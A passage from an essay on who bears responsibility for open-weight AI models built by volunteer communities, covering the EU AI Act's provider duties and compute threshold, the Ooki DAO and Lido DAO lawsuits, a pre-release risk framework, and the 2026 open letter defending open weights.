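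Buytaert's approach gives each person a job they can do. It works well when a company releases a model and a hospital installs it, but less well in a volunteer project, where the developer may be several hundred people. One person chooses the training data, another writes the code, a sponsor pays for the computers and somebody else uploads the file. Each controls a small part, and if the model causes harm, each can truthfully say that the others could have prevented it.

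When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, in writing about government officials. In a large organisation, a minister or chief executive can still answer for the result, even if they didn't cause most of it, but a volunteer project may have nobody in that position.

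The case of the nine developers shows a different limit. The eight who didn't upload the model had no control over the one who did, because they had never set up a rule he had agreed to obey. If people are responsible only for what they already control, they can avoid responsibility by never setting up such rules. Held's argument avoids this problem because it allows us to blame people for leaving a foreseeable decision to whoever acts first. The two views are compatible if the ability to set up a procedure counts as a kind of control.

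### Looking for a provider

A regulator needs an identifiable person or organisation to contact. The European Union's AI Act places most duties concerning general-purpose models on the provider, which is a person, company, public authority or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A free model can be on the market, but only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, so some hobbyists may fall outside the rules.

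Providers of general-purpose models normally have four duties:

- They must keep technical documentation for regulators.
- They must give information to companies that build on the model.
- They must have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- They must publish a summary of the training data.

The Act excuses open-source models from the first two duties if their licence allows people to use, change and share them, and if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. The other two still apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify.

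This exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protection from theft is of little use once anyone can download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises that misuse is hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

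A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on about 366 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations, or 4 per cent of the Act's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts it at more than three times the threshold. A model the size of Covenant-72B would need about 23 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Volunteer projects have mostly stayed well below it, although the Act's presumption is only a rough guide to danger.

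Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer uploads a model to a host, the developer is the provider, not the host. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. For a project like BigScience, the coordinator would probably be Hugging Face, which is sensible because Hugging Face also had the final say.

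The provider is much harder to identify in the case of the nine developers. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so the nine would probably have no duties as providers of a general-purpose model, even though their changes made the model dangerous.

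If a group with no legal form trained a large model from scratch, the Commission could treat it as an "other body" or look for an individual who had published the model. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A group with no bank account can't pay a fine, and few volunteers would want to risk being personally liable for one. They could set up a foundation before training, which would also give them a board able to decide on the release. They could instead publish the model anonymously, and the Commission would then have nobody to contact.

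### Token holders in court

American courts have already dealt with groups that claimed nobody was in charge. The founders of bZx, a cryptocurrency trading service, ran it through a company until 2021, when they transferred it to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later called Ooki DAO. One founder had told users that this would protect the service from regulators, because the founders would have nothing left to give them. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, fined the founders and sued the DAO for offering illegal trading.

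The CFTC had no address for Ooki DAO, so it delivered the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on the DAO's forum. In December 2022 a federal judge in California, William Orrick, ruled that this delivery was valid and that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment, which imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered it to shut down its website.

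Orrick held the DAO liable as a group but didn't decide whether individual token holders had to pay. In its separate order against the founders, the CFTC had claimed that anyone who voted their tokens became a member and was personally liable. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Token holders who ignored a vote would be safer from liability than those who took part, which would be a perverse result for a community trying to decide something responsibly.

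The second case concerned Lido DAO, which runs a service that lets people earn rewards on their cryptocurrency. Andrew Samuels bought its tokens, lost money and sued, claiming they were unregistered securities. In November 2024 another federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, let most of the case proceed. He rejected the argument that Lido was only software, and held that Samuels had plausibly described a general partnership, in which every partner is personally liable for the partnership's debts.

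Chhabria also held that three investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) could be partners, because Samuels claimed that they had taken a real part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't described enough involvement. At this stage the judge had to assume that Samuels's claims were true, so he didn't decide whether Lido actually was a partnership or whether the firms owed anything.

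Neither case was about AI, and trial-court rulings don't bind other courts. The rulings also matter less to a volunteer project that earns nothing, which is unlikely to be a general partnership because that requires a business run for profit. California law also protects members of a non-profit association from being liable for its debts merely because they belong to it. A network that sells tokens and pays strangers to train models looks much more like Lido.

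The judges also didn't ask whether the group had consistent beliefs and aims, as List and Pettit would. Ooki DAO could lose a lawsuit without being able to decide to defend itself. Courts can therefore find somebody to pay for harm, but this doesn't give a community a way to prevent it. The threat of a lawsuit may still encourage members to incorporate early, especially if they have money to lose.

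### Who would carry out the tests?

Risk frameworks give developers much more to do than decide whether to publish a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed for open models. It comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. Under this framework, developers should attack their own model before release, for instance by fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards. Developers should also let auditors examine the weights and compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of existing tools.

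They then put the model in one of three zones. A green-zone model can be released with ordinary documentation, a yellow-zone model needs a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. Z.AI first let approved security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

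A company can assign each of these jobs to an employee. The nine developers would have to find someone with enough computing power to attack the model properly, and someone with the expertise to judge the results. If the tests put the model in the red zone, one developer would have to say so and the other eight would have to accept it.

For models well below the frontier, Tse and colleagues suggest simpler tests and self-governance by communities and industry. This is reasonable for most models built by volunteers. Models that need the full process usually have a company or research institute behind them that can carry it out.

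It is unclear who should test the models that volunteers adapt from powerful ones. Tse and colleagues say that developers should test again after any important change to a model's training or tools, but the original developer can't test every version that others make. A hosting site could require test results before listing adapted versions of the most capable models, since it is the only party that all its uploaders must deal with. But it would need staff to check the results, and uploaders could use another site.

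*Beyond the Binary* counts open-source communities among the "builders and enablers" of advanced AI, alongside developers, funders and investors. That describes what they do, but as Lawford-Smith points out, when a duty is given to a whole community, no particular member knows whether to act. A project could avoid this by naming, before training begins, who will run the tests and who can stop the release.

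### Who speaks for open-source AI?

Governments that consider restricting open models also need to know whom to consult. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of cracking down on Chinese AI after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Buytaert, Axios reported that officials had considered measures that could stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

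A week after Kimi K3's release, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. It concedes that open weights carry risks but argues against prohibiting them, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and relying on a few closed models is risky too. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions".

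The letter has no named author. Shepard describes a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft "shepherded" it. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, counts 35 companies among the first signatories. By 2 August, Willison counted 235, including OpenAI, which joined late.

Most of the letter's signatories are businesses, including chip makers, cloud companies and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, one of the firms in the Lido case. Several organisations closer to open-source communities also signed, among them EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. The Open Source Initiative, LAION, Ai2, Debian and the Apache Software Foundation aren't on the list. They may have disagreed with the letter, or nobody may have asked them to sign.

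The signatories also had different reasons for signing. Shepard points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that Mozilla is very different from many of the other signatories but agrees with the letter's substance. He argues that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people critics of open models worry about were never customers. The second claim is too strong, because some people misuse closed models through ordinary accounts, which the company can close. But he is right that closing accounts does not affect open models already in circulation.

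Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. According to Buytaert, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The two sides therefore disagreed more about when a government should be able to stop a release than about whether open models should exist.

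The letter gives the positions of organisations, so it can't show what the people who build and adapt open models think. EleutherAI's name on the list doesn't mean that everyone on its chat server agreed, and the nine developers couldn't have signed as a group without first deciding who could sign for them. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of the leading AI companies signed a separate letter as individuals, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Volunteers could do the same, which would show how many of them held a view without claiming to speak for the rest.

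At the end of July, officials had only discussed restricting Chinese models. Krikorian complained that the US government increasingly treated AI as a national security asset to be controlled, and doubted that it could control models from companies outside its reach. The government could more easily restrict American companies that use those models. Such a rule would also affect volunteers who build on American versions of Chinese models, whether or not anyone had signed a letter on their behalf.
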